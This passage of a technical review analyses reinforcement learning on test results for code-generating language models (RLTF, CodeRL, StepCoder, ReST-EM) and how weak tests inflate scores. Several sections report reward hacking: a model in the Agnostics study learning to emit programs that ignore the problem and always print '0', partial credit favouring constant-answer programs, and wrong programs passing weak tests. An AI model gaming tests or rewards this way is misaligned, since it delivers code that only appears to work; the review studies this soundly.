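| Signal | Reward | Tokens it applies to | Baseline |
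|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −1.0, −0.6, −0.3 or +1.0 | whole program | yes |
| Fine | −0.3 or 0 | faulty line or whole program | no |
| Adaptive | from −0.3 to +1.0 | whole program | yes |

The coarse signal is CodeRL's scale, from −1.0 for a syntax error to +1.0 for passing every test.

The fine-grained signal applies to programs that end in an error. Liu and colleagues manually sorted Python's error types by how well their messages locate the fault.

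| Part of the program that the fine signal penalizes | Errors |
|---|---|
| The line named in the message | wrong index, type or value; unknown name, key or import; division by zero; missing input; most syntax errors; any type not listed |
| The whole program | timeout; endless recursion; a program cut off at the length limit |
| Nothing | wrong indentation; incomplete triple quotes |

A timeout usually comes from the choice of algorithm rather than from any single line. Indentation errors can have so many causes that Liu and colleagues chose not to guess at one, so a program with such an error receives only the other two signals.

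A penalty on a single line would have little effect next to one on every token, so RLTF multiplies the single-line penalty by *T*/(*E* − *S*), the length of the program divided by the length of the penalized part. For a 200-token program with a 10-token faulty line, RLTF multiplies the penalty by 20. Each of the ten tokens gets −0.3 × 20 = −6, for a total of −60, the same as a penalty of −0.3 on all 200 tokens. If the line had four tokens, each would get −15.

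The line in the message is where Python stopped, which may not be where the programmer went wrong. Take an invented program for Allen's withdrawal with a complete list of bills:

```python
n = input()
count = 0
for bill in [100, 20, 10, 5, 1]:
    count += n // bill
    n %= bill
print(count)
```

The first line leaves *n* as text. Python reports a type error on the fourth line, where the program tries to divide that text by a number, so RLTF penalizes the fourth line. The model gets no direct signal about the first line, where most programmers would make the correction. Kulal and colleagues had met the same difficulty with compiler messages. The penalty may still help, because it lowers the probability of the fourth line given everything before it, including the unconverted input. The model could learn to write `int(n)` there.

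This method takes less compute than CodeRL's critic, needs no training, and identifies with certainty where the program stopped. (Liu and colleagues mention a critic when they describe the framework, but none of their loss formulas includes one.) Its weakness is that a wrong answer produces no error message. The withdrawal program that omits the ten-dollar bill runs to the end, so there is no line to penalize.

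### Credit for some of the tests

For programs that run but fail, RLTF has the adaptive signal:

$$R_{\text{adaptive}} = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{all tests}}$$

A program that passes no tests gets −0.3 and one that passes all of them gets +1.0, as on the coarse scale. A program that passes 7 of 20 tests gets −0.3 + 1.3 × 0.35 = 0.155, and each additional test passed adds 0.065.

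The table adds the coarse and adaptive rewards for programs that run without errors, before RLTF subtracts the baseline.

| Tests passed | Coarse | Adaptive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 7 of 20 | −0.3 | 0.155 | −0.145 |
| 12 of 20 | −0.3 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 19 of 20 | −0.3 | 0.935 | 0.635 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Passing the last test raises the sum of the coarse and adaptive signals by 1.365, about as much as passing the first 19 combined (1.235). The coarse signal therefore adds a large extra reward for passing every test, which the adaptive signal alone would not give.

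The baseline for both signals is the reward of the best program the model has written so far for the same problem. Liu and colleagues chose it so that the model would keep improving on its own best result. Suppose the best earlier program passed 7 of 20 tests. A new program that passes 10 gets an adaptive difference of 0.35 − 0.155 = +0.195, and one that passes 5 gets 0.025 − 0.155 = −0.13. The coarse difference is zero in both cases, because all three programs failed a test. A model trained with CodeRL would have learned nothing here, whereas one trained with RLTF learns to prefer the program that passes 10.

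Such a baseline is demanding, since most samples score below the best one so far. Once the model has solved a problem, both baselines are 1.0, so every later correct program has a difference of zero and every failure is made less likely. If a model solves a problem by luck once in a thousand attempts, these two signals don't reinforce the second success. Correct programs then become more likely only indirectly, as failures become less likely. As with CodeRL's baseline, this balances out only with many samples from the current model, so RLTF's baseline makes fresh samples more important. The fine signal has no baseline, because Liu and colleagues found it hard to define one for a single line, so it can only penalize.

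### A program that always prints "NO"

Partial credit can give a program that ignores its input a higher reward than a serious attempt. In an invented example, not a finding of the RLTF paper, a yes-or-no problem has 20 tests, 12 of which expect the answer NO. A program that always prints "NO" passes 60% of the tests and gets an adaptive reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.48. A serious attempt that passes 7 tests gets 0.155. If the serious attempt is the best program so far, the constant program's reward is 0.325 higher, so training makes the constant program more probable. The constant program is also very short, so a model can easily find it.

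Something similar happened later in *Agnostics (2025)*, which trained Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on contest problems in the programming language Lua. A program that passed all tests earned 1, and one that ran without crashing but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2. The partial reward rose faster during training than the full one. The model's output often introduced a "draft" and then gave a program that ignored the problem, such as one that always printed "0". The model also solved fewer problems than the project's regular model. The 0.2 was easier to get than RLTF's adaptive reward because it did not depend on passing any test. In that respect it was closer to the coarse scale, where a program that runs and fails also gets more than one that crashes.

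Partial credit can mislead training even when a program is a real attempt at the problem. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward of 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise with a reward equal to the share of tests passed, keeping everything else the same. For each problem the model wrote 16 programs, and the training algorithm compared each program's reward with the group's. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread of the rewards, while RLOO subtracts the average of the other 15. Neither algorithm uses a critic.

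| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all or nothing (%) | pass@1, share of tests (%) | pass@16, all or nothing (%) | pass@16, share of tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

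Rewarding the share of tests passed made no consistent difference to pass@1. It lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons, although a two-point difference is only about eight of the 403 test problems. With GRPO, the first model learned faster at the start and then lost its lead. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training.

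The reason is clear from one of their cases, where the task is to replace every number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied everything together and divided by each number in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it too slow. Another was closer to the efficient solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Scoring by the share of tests passed ranks the slow program higher, although the other is easier to correct.

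To see how common this is, Li, Liu and colleagues took 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 programs was correct, and had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, judge which failures were close to a correct reference solution. In 318 of these groups of 16, some failures were close to the reference and others took a wrong direction. In 116 of those 318, the best-scoring program that took a wrong direction passed more tests than the best-scoring program close to the reference. The judge counted a different core algorithm as a wrong direction, which may penalize sound programs that do not resemble the reference, as PPOCoder's matching terms did. A second measurement, which did not depend on the judge, found that a single training step on such a group hardly changed the probability of the correct solution, because the effects of different programs largely cancelled out.

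These models solved between 23% and 46% of the test problems on the first attempt, while CodeT5 solved about 1.3% of APPS. A much weaker model learns almost nothing from an all-or-nothing reward, so the comparison does not prove that the adaptive signal was a mistake in 2023. However, partial credit helped very little on average on the 392 problems without a correct sample, which are closer to CodeT5's situation.

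*Beyond Binary (2026)* still argues for partial credit because all-or-nothing rewards are too sparse, and it looks for reliable ways to give that credit. *StepCoder (2024)* dealt with sparse rewards differently, by splitting long programming tasks into shorter code-completion tasks. In its own tests, it scored just under two points higher than RLTF on both HumanEval and MBPP.

### What each part added

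Liu and colleagues added the signals one at a time and tested each model on the 5,000 APPS test problems. All the figures are without critic sampling. Liu and colleagues sampled programs randomly, while Le and colleagues used beam search, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Training signals | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) | pass@10 (%) | pass@100 (%) | pass@1000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
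| Supervised only | 1.30 | 3.39 | 4.68 | 10.51 | 17.80 |
| Supervised and coarse | 1.37 | 3.50 | 4.92 | 10.63 | 18.31 |
| The same, plus fine | 1.41 | 3.67 | 5.10 | 11.08 | 19.32 |
| The same, plus adaptive | 1.45 | 3.78 | 5.21 | 11.23 | 19.92 |

Every addition helped in every column, and that consistency is more convincing than any single difference. Together, the additions raised pass@1 by 0.15 points, or seven to eight problems out of 5,000, and pass@1000 by 2.12 points, or 106 problems. Both gains are about 12% in relative terms. Unlike in Bunel and colleagues' Karel experiments, then, the benefit did not shrink as the number of samples grew.

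Liu and colleagues say the fine signal contributed the most. It did at pass@5, pass@100 and pass@1000, but the coarse signal contributed more at pass@1 and pass@10. The fine and adaptive signals without the coarse one reached 1.38%, almost the same as the coarse signal alone.

The size of the penalty on a faulty line hardly mattered. Penalties from −0.1 to −0.5 all gave scores between 1.36% and 1.40%, while a penalty of zero gave 1.31%. Since 1.31% is close to the score of supervised training alone, this experiment probably left out the other two signals. If so, the fine signal alone did at least as well as the coarse one.

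A second experiment separated fresh samples from the additional signals.

| Samples | Coarse signal only, pass@1 (%) | All three signals, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| Fresh | 1.37 | 1.45 |

With a fixed set of samples and the coarse signal, reinforcement learning did not improve on the 1.30% that supervised training alone had reached. Most of Le and colleagues' variants had likewise failed to improve on their warm start. Switching to fresh samples added 0.08 points, while keeping the fixed set and adding the two extra signals added 0.05. Liu and colleagues stress that the extra signals helped more when the samples were fresh, adding 0.08 points, and suggest that more of a model's errors are exposed when it keeps writing new programs. But the difference between 0.05 and 0.08 is one or two problems, far too few to support an explanation.

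The temperature at which the model wrote its training samples had a larger effect than the fine and adaptive signals together. The sampling program divides the network's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At 1.0 the model samples from its own distribution, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would have about 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.2. Pass@1 was 1.34% after training with samples at 0.2, 1.37% at 0.6 and 1.45% at 1.0. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied programs. Another possible reason is that the policy gradient assumes samples come from the model's own distribution, and this assumption holds only at 1.0.

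RLTF achieved more with a larger model, the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen. Its pass@1 score rose from 1.64% to 2.04%, or from 82 problems to 102, and its pass@1000 score rose from 21.44% to 23.96%. The relative gain at pass@1 was 24%, twice that of CodeT5. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more. They may be right, but two models cannot establish a trend, and CodeGen also differs from CodeT5 in its architecture and pre-training. The result does make it less likely that the small gain with CodeT5 was due to chance.

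### Fewer crashes, more wrong answers

Liu and colleagues then examined how CodeGen's programs failed before and after training, using about 20 programs for each of the 5,000 test problems. The share that ended in an error fell and the share that passed rose, most clearly on introductory problems. The share that ran to the end and gave a wrong answer also rose, because many programs that no longer crashed were still incorrect. Among the errors, syntax errors declined the most. Timeouts became slightly more common, which Liu and colleagues explain in the same way, since a program has to be free of other errors before it can run for too long.

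The RLTF paper concludes that the method corrects syntax errors and crashes more effectively than errors of logic. This would be expected from its signals, since a crash comes with a line number and a concentrated penalty, while a wrong answer yields only a count of passed tests. The signals may not be the whole reason, because a missing bracket is also easier to correct than a wrong algorithm. PPOCoder's reward for compiling had similarly removed compile errors from translated programs, while the share that failed a test rose.

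Liu and colleagues note that the tests in existing datasets may not be varied enough, so a program that passes them during training may still be wrong, and the model is then rewarded for incorrect code. They propose having language models write more varied and accurate tests, and using static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it, to give more detailed feedback. The table of error types is also specific to Python and had to be compiled by hand, so using RLTF with another programming language would mean classifying that language's errors again.

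## How much training on test results improved the models

On APPS, reinforcement learning on test results raised CodeT5's pass@1 by 0 to 0.5 percentage points. CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF all started from CodeT5, and each team reported better results than earlier systems. But the published scores combine the effects of the base model, supervised training on human solutions, reinforcement learning, and whatever the system does at test time to choose or rewrite programs. The teams also generated the programs they evaluated in different ways, which affected the scores more than the reward did.

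### The APPS scores side by side

The table lists the scores that Le and colleagues at Salesforce, Shojaee and colleagues at Virginia Tech, and Liu and colleagues at Tencent published for the 5,000 test problems. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Liu and colleagues used a total of 0.95.

| System | Published by | Decoding | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) |
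|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, original pre-training, supervised | Salesforce | beam search | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| CodeT5, improved pre-training, supervised | Salesforce | beam search | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| CodeRL | Salesforce | beam search | 2.20 | 3.10 |
| CodeRL with critic sampling | Salesforce | nucleus sampling and example tests | 2.69 | 6.81 |
| CodeRL | Virginia Tech | not stated | 1.71 | 3.51 |
| PPOCoder | Virginia Tech | not stated | 1.74 | 3.56 |
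| CodeT5, supervised | Tencent | nucleus sampling | 1.30 | 3.39 |
| CodeRL, released model | Tencent | nucleus sampling | 1.30 | 3.32 |
| PPOCoder, rescaled | Tencent | calculated | 1.32 | 3.37 |
| RLTF | Tencent | nucleus sampling | 1.45 | 3.78 |
| RLTF with critic sampling | Tencent | nucleus sampling and example tests | 3.27 | 7.80 |

Even without critic sampling, CodeRL has three different pass@1 scores: 2.20%, 1.71% and 1.30%. The gap between the highest and lowest is 45 problems, which is larger than the ten-problem gain CodeRL got from reinforcement learning.

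The decoding method can explain a gap of this kind. Suppose a model gives a correct program a probability of 40% on one problem, where it is the most likely program, and 10% on another, where a wrong program is more likely. Beam search looks for the most likely program, so it solves only the first problem, for a pass@1 of 50%. A single random sample solves the two problems 40% and 10% of the time, an average of 25%. With five random samples the average rises to 67%, while five near-identical beam-search outputs still solve only the first problem. The real scores show the same pattern. When Liu and colleagues ran the released CodeRL model with nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.6, pass@1 was lower and pass@5 higher than Le and colleagues had reported. Other users had found this too.

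PPOCoder's gain is harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues list CodeT5 at 1.30% and PPOCoder at 1.74%, but they presumably copied their CodeT5 figures from Le and colleagues, whose published figures are identical at all three model sizes and every level of difficulty. If so, the 0.44-point gain comes from comparing two laboratories' evaluations, which may have used different decoding, and it cannot confidently be credited to reinforcement learning.

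The rescaled figure of 1.32% for PPOCoder adds no evidence. Shojaee and colleagues had not released their APPS code or models, so Liu and colleagues took their own measurement of CodeRL, 1.30%, and scaled it by PPOCoder's published lead over CodeRL (1.30 × 1.74/1.71 ≈ 1.32). This assumes that a lead of one or two problems would remain if the decoding changed. On the published scores, PPOCoder is ahead of RLTF at pass@1 and behind it at pass@5.

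The Tencent rows that share a decoding method give the cleanest comparison in the table. In those rows, the released CodeRL model does no better than supervised training alone (1.30% for both at pass@1, and 17.78% against 17.80% at pass@1000). Le and colleagues, however, had found that CodeRL's advantage on competition-level problems grew with the number of samples. Both findings could be right if Tencent's supervised model was better trained than Salesforce's, but nobody has checked. RLTF shows a gain of 0.15 points in the same Tencent rows.

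Other factors raised the score more than training on test results did. In Le and colleagues' experiments, increasing CodeT5 from 60 million to 770 million parameters raised pass@1 from 0.68% to 1.30%, and better pre-training raised it to 2.00%. Critic sampling at test time raised RLTF's score from 1.45% to 3.27%, a gain about twelve times as large as the gain from its training. Liu and colleagues had to rebuild critic sampling from its description because Salesforce had not released the code. They let the system write five programs per round even when measuring pass@1. They regard critic sampling as a way to use a model better, not to train it better, and recommend comparing training methods without it.

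CodeRL's pass@80 on MBPP also varies by paper, from 63.0% in those from Salesforce and Virginia Tech to 68.1% in the one from Tencent, where Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2. A higher temperature gives more varied programs, which helps when only one of 80 has to be right, so decoding is again the likely reason. PPOCoder scores 68.2%, so it leads CodeRL by either 5.2 points or 0.1, depending on which CodeRL score is used. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the lead to the KL penalty, which they say reduces memorization, but there may be no real difference to explain.

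RLTF reached 71.3% on MBPP. Its advantage over CodeRL was clearer with a single attempt, where it scored 30.4% against CodeRL's 25.7%. This is better evidence that RLTF's extra signals help than any of the APPS results, but the table doesn't include a model trained only with supervised learning, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added in total.

### How much could be chance

RLTF's gain of 0.15 points on APPS corresponds to 7.5 problems out of 5,000. If a model with a success rate *p* writes one program for each of *N* problems, the standard error of its score, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

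$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For *p* = 0.014 and *N* = 5,000, the standard error is about 0.17 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, measured independently, has a standard error of about 0.23 points. By this estimate, RLTF's gain at pass@1 is well within the range expected from chance alone.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes one program per problem. Averaging results over more programs reduces the effect of sampling luck. With 1,000 samples per problem, as many as pass@1000 requires, sampling luck would contribute no more than 0.17/√1000, or about 0.005 points. The choice of problems would still matter, since another 5,000 might have suited one model better than the other.

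Comparing the models problem by problem reduces that second kind of uncertainty, because both attempt the same problems and the thousands that neither can solve add nothing to the difference between them. When each model submits one program per problem, the standard error of the net gain is roughly the square root of the number of problems on which their results differ. CodeRL's net gain of ten involved at least 18 such problems. If there were exactly 18, the standard error would be about 4.2 problems and a gain of ten would look real. If there were 100, the standard error would be ten and the gain could easily be luck. A list of the problems each model solved would show how many results differed, but the papers report only totals.

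None of the three papers gives a confidence interval for its APPS scores. An interval calculated across problems would still leave out the randomness of training, which can make two runs of the same recipe score differently. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw a sign of this in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), when a model trained on 4,000 mathematics questions scored slightly lower than one trained on 2,000. They wanted to repeat the runs to measure the variation but could not afford to.

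RLTF's gains with many samples are harder to attribute to chance. It raised pass@1000 by 106 problems with CodeT5 and by 126 with the larger CodeGen. These gains are 2.7 and 3.0 standard errors by the pessimistic formula, which treats the two scores as independent. I think RLTF probably improved both models, even though the score most people quote, pass@1 with CodeT5, hardly shows it.

### Training only on the programs that pass

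Singh and colleagues trained much larger models with ReST-EM, a simpler method that has no critic, baseline or penalties. The model writes 64 programs for each training problem, a script runs them on the tests, and only the programs that pass go into a new training set. Supervised fine-tuning on that set produces the next model, which can write programs for another round.

The procedure is closely related to the policy gradient. If *p*_old is the model that wrote the programs and *r(W)* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, each round maximizes

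$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\, r(W) \log p_\theta(W \mid D) \,\big]$$

Failed programs contribute zero, so the formula reduces to the supervised loss on the passing ones. At the start of the first round, when *p_θ* and *p*_old are both the base model, its gradient is also the REINFORCE gradient. The methods then diverge because REINFORCE keeps sampling from the latest model, while ReST-EM samples once per round. Sampling once per round makes ReST-EM easier to run with very large models, since writing programs and training on them can happen separately. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, an older statistical method that alternates between two similar steps.

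Singh and colleagues kept at most ten passing programs per problem. Without the limit, an easy problem might supply 60 programs and a hard problem only one, and the model would train mostly on what it could already do. In each round they also fine-tuned the original base model instead of the previous round's model. The two starting points gave similar results on APPS, but starting from the base model transferred much better to HumanEval.

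Singh and colleagues trained on 2,342 introductory APPS problems and tested only on introductory problems. PaLM 2-S*, a version of Google's PaLM 2 for code, gained 5.6 points, and the larger PaLM 2-L gained 6.4, both much more than CodeT5 had gained. APPS has 1,000 introductory test problems, and if they used all of them, the standard error of one score is at most 1.6 points.

Most of the gain came in the first round. After the second, both the APPS and HumanEval scores fell, although performance on the training problems kept rising. Each round used new programs for the same problems, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to this small set. On mathematics, with 7,500 training questions, further rounds kept helping. Checking the programs with tests therefore did not remove the difficulty Le and colleagues had when they kept training CodeT5 on human solutions.

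Training on the models' own passing programs also worked better than training on human solutions, especially for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues admit that this comparison is not entirely fair, because their method can supply several correct solutions per problem. When they compared one solution per question from each source, the model's own solutions still worked better, but they ran this test only on mathematics. They guess that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it would write.

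The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L beat its base model at every number of samples, usually by the widest margin at pass@1. With CodeRL and RLTF, the gain in percentage points had instead grown with the number of samples. The difference may be partly arithmetic, because a model that solves 1% of problems on its first attempt has few successes to build on at pass@1, while a strong model given many samples already solves most of the problems it can.

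### The older methods on a stronger model

*StepCoder*, a February 2024 paper from a team led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, compared all the methods from one starting point, which the CodeT5 papers had not done. It applied plain PPO, PPOCoder, RLTF and its own method to DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, using the same dataset throughout.

That dataset was APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS. The Fudan team had found APPS problems that lacked inputs, outputs or a reference solution, and reference solutions that did not run or did not produce the expected output. They ran the tests and checked each problem by hand, then corrected the expected output or dropped the problem. This left 7,456 of the 10,000 problems. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable, because APPS+ has an easier mix of problems and fewer tests for each. The cleaning removed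 about a fifth of the introductory and interview problems but 57% of the competition problems (775 of 1,361). APPS+ has only three tests per problem on average, compared with about 21 in the APPS test set, so a wrong program is more likely to pass.

StepCoder changes two things in PPO and keeps CodeRL's reward scale. The first is a curriculum. Early in training, the model receives the problem together with most of a reference solution and only has to write the end. Once enough of its completions pass, the starting point moves earlier, until the model writes the whole program.

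The starting points are the solution's conditional statements, where a program branches. Suppose a solution has four of them and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.3. It would write the whole program correctly 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). Under the team's rule, such a solution has two stages. In the first, the model writes only the last two statements, and it succeeds 9% of the time. If training raises the probability for each of those two to 0.6, the model will write the whole program correctly 3.2% of the time when the second stage begins, four times as often as before.

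The other change excludes from the update every token that did not run during the tests. In the team's example, one test executes only 75% of a reference solution. Suppose a program for Allen's withdrawal has a separate branch for an amount of zero, and no test uses zero. That branch cannot have affected the verdict. Without this change, a pass would reinforce the branch even if it were wrong, and a failure elsewhere would penalize it even if it were right.

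The table gives pass@1 after each kind of training. The HumanEval and MBPP columns show transfer to problems outside the training set.

| Training of DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | APPS+ (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| Supervised, on APPS+ solutions | 29.8 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| Plain PPO | 31.7 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| PPOCoder | 32.1 | 76.8 | 63.8 |
| RLTF | 32.7 | 76.8 | 65.2 |
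| StepCoder | 36.1 | 78.7 | 67.0 |
| StepCoder without the curriculum | 34.6 | – | – |
| StepCoder without the mask | 35.5 | – | – |

The APPS+ test set is about a quarter of the dataset, roughly 1,840 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. PPOCoder scored 0.4 points higher than plain PPO, and RLTF scored 0.6 points higher than PPOCoder. These gaps are too small to rank the three methods. StepCoder beat RLTF by 3.4 points, which is just over two standard errors of the difference if one again treats the scores as independent. But the Fudan team applied the competing methods itself, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully. StepCoder's curriculum alone improved on plain PPO by 3.8 points, its mask alone by 2.9, and the two together by 4.4.

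Supervised training added only 0.6 points on APPS+, and on HumanEval the model solved 37 fewer of the 164 problems. A few of these failures came from wrong function names, but most of the programs were incorrect. Reinforcement learning barely changed the HumanEval score, and StepCoder improved it by only one problem. The team concludes that reinforcement learning can improve performance on unseen tasks. The MBPP result gives that some support, but the HumanEval result mainly shows that reinforcement learning avoided the losses caused by supervised training.

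Supervised training gave CodeT5 nearly all of its performance, and reinforcement learning added a little. For DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, reinforcement learning on contest problems helped more than supervised training on them. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of code and then instruction-tuned, which is supervised training on examples of requests and good responses. The base version, without instruction tuning, solved 10.9% of APPS+, and the instruction-tuned version solved 29.2%. That gain was larger than any from reinforcement learning.

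A stronger model also writes more correct programs to reward. The Fudan team drew 16 programs per problem. On average, 4.7 of them are correct at a success rate of 29.2%, compared with 0.2 at CodeT5's 1.3%. This may be why plain PPO gained 2.5 points over the untrained model, most of RLTF's 3.5-point gain. Partial credit and penalties for single lines let a model learn from failures, which matters less when successes are common.

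In relative terms, though, RLTF raised both models' scores by about 12%, CodeT5's from 1.30% to 1.45% and DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct's from 29.2% to 32.7%. The datasets differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that the larger gains in percentage points by 2024 came partly from starting with a much better model rather than from a better method.

### Test results as a reward since 2025

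In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes how it trained a reasoning model. For mathematics, the reward came from a rule that compared the final answer with the known one. For programming problems like those on the practice site LeetCode, it came from a compiler and a fixed set of tests. A second reward enforced the output format. DeepSeek chose such rules over a learned reward model because it had found that the model being trained could exploit a learned one during large-scale reinforcement learning.

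DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with GRPO and without the supervised warm start that Bunel and colleagues and Le and colleagues had found necessary for their much weaker models. The training mixed code with mathematics and other tasks, so the final scores don't measure the effect of the tests alone.

Researchers in 2026 still use tests but disagree about the details of the reward. Li, Liu and colleagues, for example, compare all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit. The contest scores in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, like CodeRL's best-known scores, combine the effects of training on execution results and refining answers at test time.

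## Wrong programs that pass: measuring and repairing weak tests

CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF all used tests from the APPS dataset both as a reward and to measure success. If those tests accept wrong programs, the reward and the score are both too high. While building AlphaCode's dataset, Li and colleagues read passing programs by hand and found that more than half of those they read from APPS were wrong.

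### Fifty passing programs from each dataset

For each dataset, the AlphaCode team randomly picked 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had solved and examined one passing program per problem. They looked for false positives and slow positives (programs that give correct answers but would exceed the problem's real time or memory limit). The paper reports no margins of error, so the table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

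| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | False positives (%) | False or slow positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60 (45–74) | 70 (55–82) |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30 (18–45) | not applicable |
| CodeContests before repair | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62 (47–75) | 88 (76–95) |
| CodeContests after repair | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4 (0.5–14) | 46 (32–61) |

The 4% represents two programs, so the true rate could be several times higher, though even 14% would be far below the rate before the repair. The number of tests alone does not explain the differences between datasets, since APPS has almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval but twice the false positive rate. Li and colleagues point out that a dataset with a high average can still contain problems with very few tests, and that many tests may check nearly the same case.

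Later work has misread two of these figures. In *HARDTESTGEN*, a paper on generating better tests, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) write that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. But the audit examined one program per solved problem, so 60% is the share of solved problems for which the examined program was wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 correct programs for each of four easy problems, and one wrong program that passes for each of six hard ones. Examining one program per problem gives a false-positive rate of 60%, although only six of the 4,006 passing programs, or 0.15%, are wrong.

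After the repair, the CodeContests tests still passed correct but too slow programs on 42% of the problems examined, up from 26% (88 minus 62) before it. He, Choi and colleagues write that 46% of the programs that pass are correct but too slow, but the 46% includes the 4% that were wrong. The repair removed most of the wrong programs but let slow ones through, so slow programs became a larger share of those that remained.

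### Why more samples expose weaker tests

Suppose that a model never writes a correct program for some problem, but that each sample has a small probability *q* of being wrong and passing anyway. The chance that at least one of *n* samples passes is

$$1 - (1-q)^n \approx 1 - e^{-nq}$$

If *q* is 0.00001, the problem counts as solved 0.2% of the time with 200 samples, 9.5% of the time with 10,000, and almost always with a million.

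Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. On each of 30, the model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts. It can't solve the other 70, but a wrong program passes their tests with the probability above.

| Samples per problem | Problems really solved | Problems wrongly counted as solved | False positives among "solved" problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 6.7 | 18 |
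| 1,000,000 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The model and the tests are the same in every row. The rates in this kind of audit therefore depend on the amount of sampling as well as the tests, so they do not rank datasets by test quality. The 62% for unrepaired CodeContests comes from a hundred times as many samples as the 60% for APPS, which might well have been higher with a million samples per problem. The result for the repaired dataset is more impressive because few wrong programs passed its tests even after a million attempts. Li and colleagues make this point and add that the other two datasets have simpler problems, which should have lowered their rates.

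The calculation also affects how to interpret scores like pass@1000. Wrong passes matter most on problems that the model solves once in a thousand attempts or not at all, where a single pass raises pass@1000 but barely changes pass@1. RLTF's 106 extra problems at pass@1000 were the best evidence that its training helped CodeT5 on APPS, and some of them may be false positives. The supervised model in that comparison faced the same tests, so the gain may still be real, but it is less certain than its statistical margin suggests.

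### How DeepMind built and repaired CodeContests

Codeforces publishes its hidden tests after each contest but cuts off any longer than about 400 characters. A team that collects tests from the site therefore gets only the short ones in full. Before the repair, the CodeContests validation problems had 12.4 tests on average.

Li and colleagues made more test inputs by mutation, slightly changing existing ones. Their script flipped bits in binary inputs, randomly raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. If it changed the example amount in Allen's withdrawal from 43 dollars to 53, the program that leaves out the ten-dollar bill would print 7 instead of 6 and fail.

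A mutated input has no known correct output, and it may break the problem's rules. The team therefore ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 printed the same output. The script stopped after 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem. For 6.3% of problems, it produced fewer than 200 tests because the input format was too complicated.

The team then kept only validation and test problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different expected outputs among them. Otherwise, a program that always prints YES could pass every test for a problem whose tests all expect YES.

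They also split the data by date so that a model could not pass by copying solutions from the training data. All training data appeared online before any validation problem, and all validation problems before any test problem. To check this, the team tried one solution from each training problem on the validation problems. These solutions solved none of the validation problems, compared with 4.1% when the data was split randomly.

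The 4% false-positive rate applies to the validation problems, which have an average of 190 generated tests each. Training problems average only 79, and the team did not apply the last filter to them. Reinforcement learning on the training problems therefore rewards programs based on weaker tests than those in the audit.

Mutation does little to expose slow programs because a small change to a short input gives another short input. Random large inputs may not help either. He, Choi and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. The slow method walks from each node to the root separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes and an average depth of 12, that takes about 1.2 million steps, which is quick. If the tree is a single long chain, it takes about five billion, so someone has to think of testing a chain to catch the slow program.

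### Eighty times as many tests for HumanEval

HumanEval's problems are much simpler, but its tests still miss many errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind RLTF) describes EvalPlus, which adds tests to an existing benchmark. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs and asks for difficult new inputs. A script mutates about 30 of these per problem into roughly a thousand more. EvalPlus then runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares their outputs.

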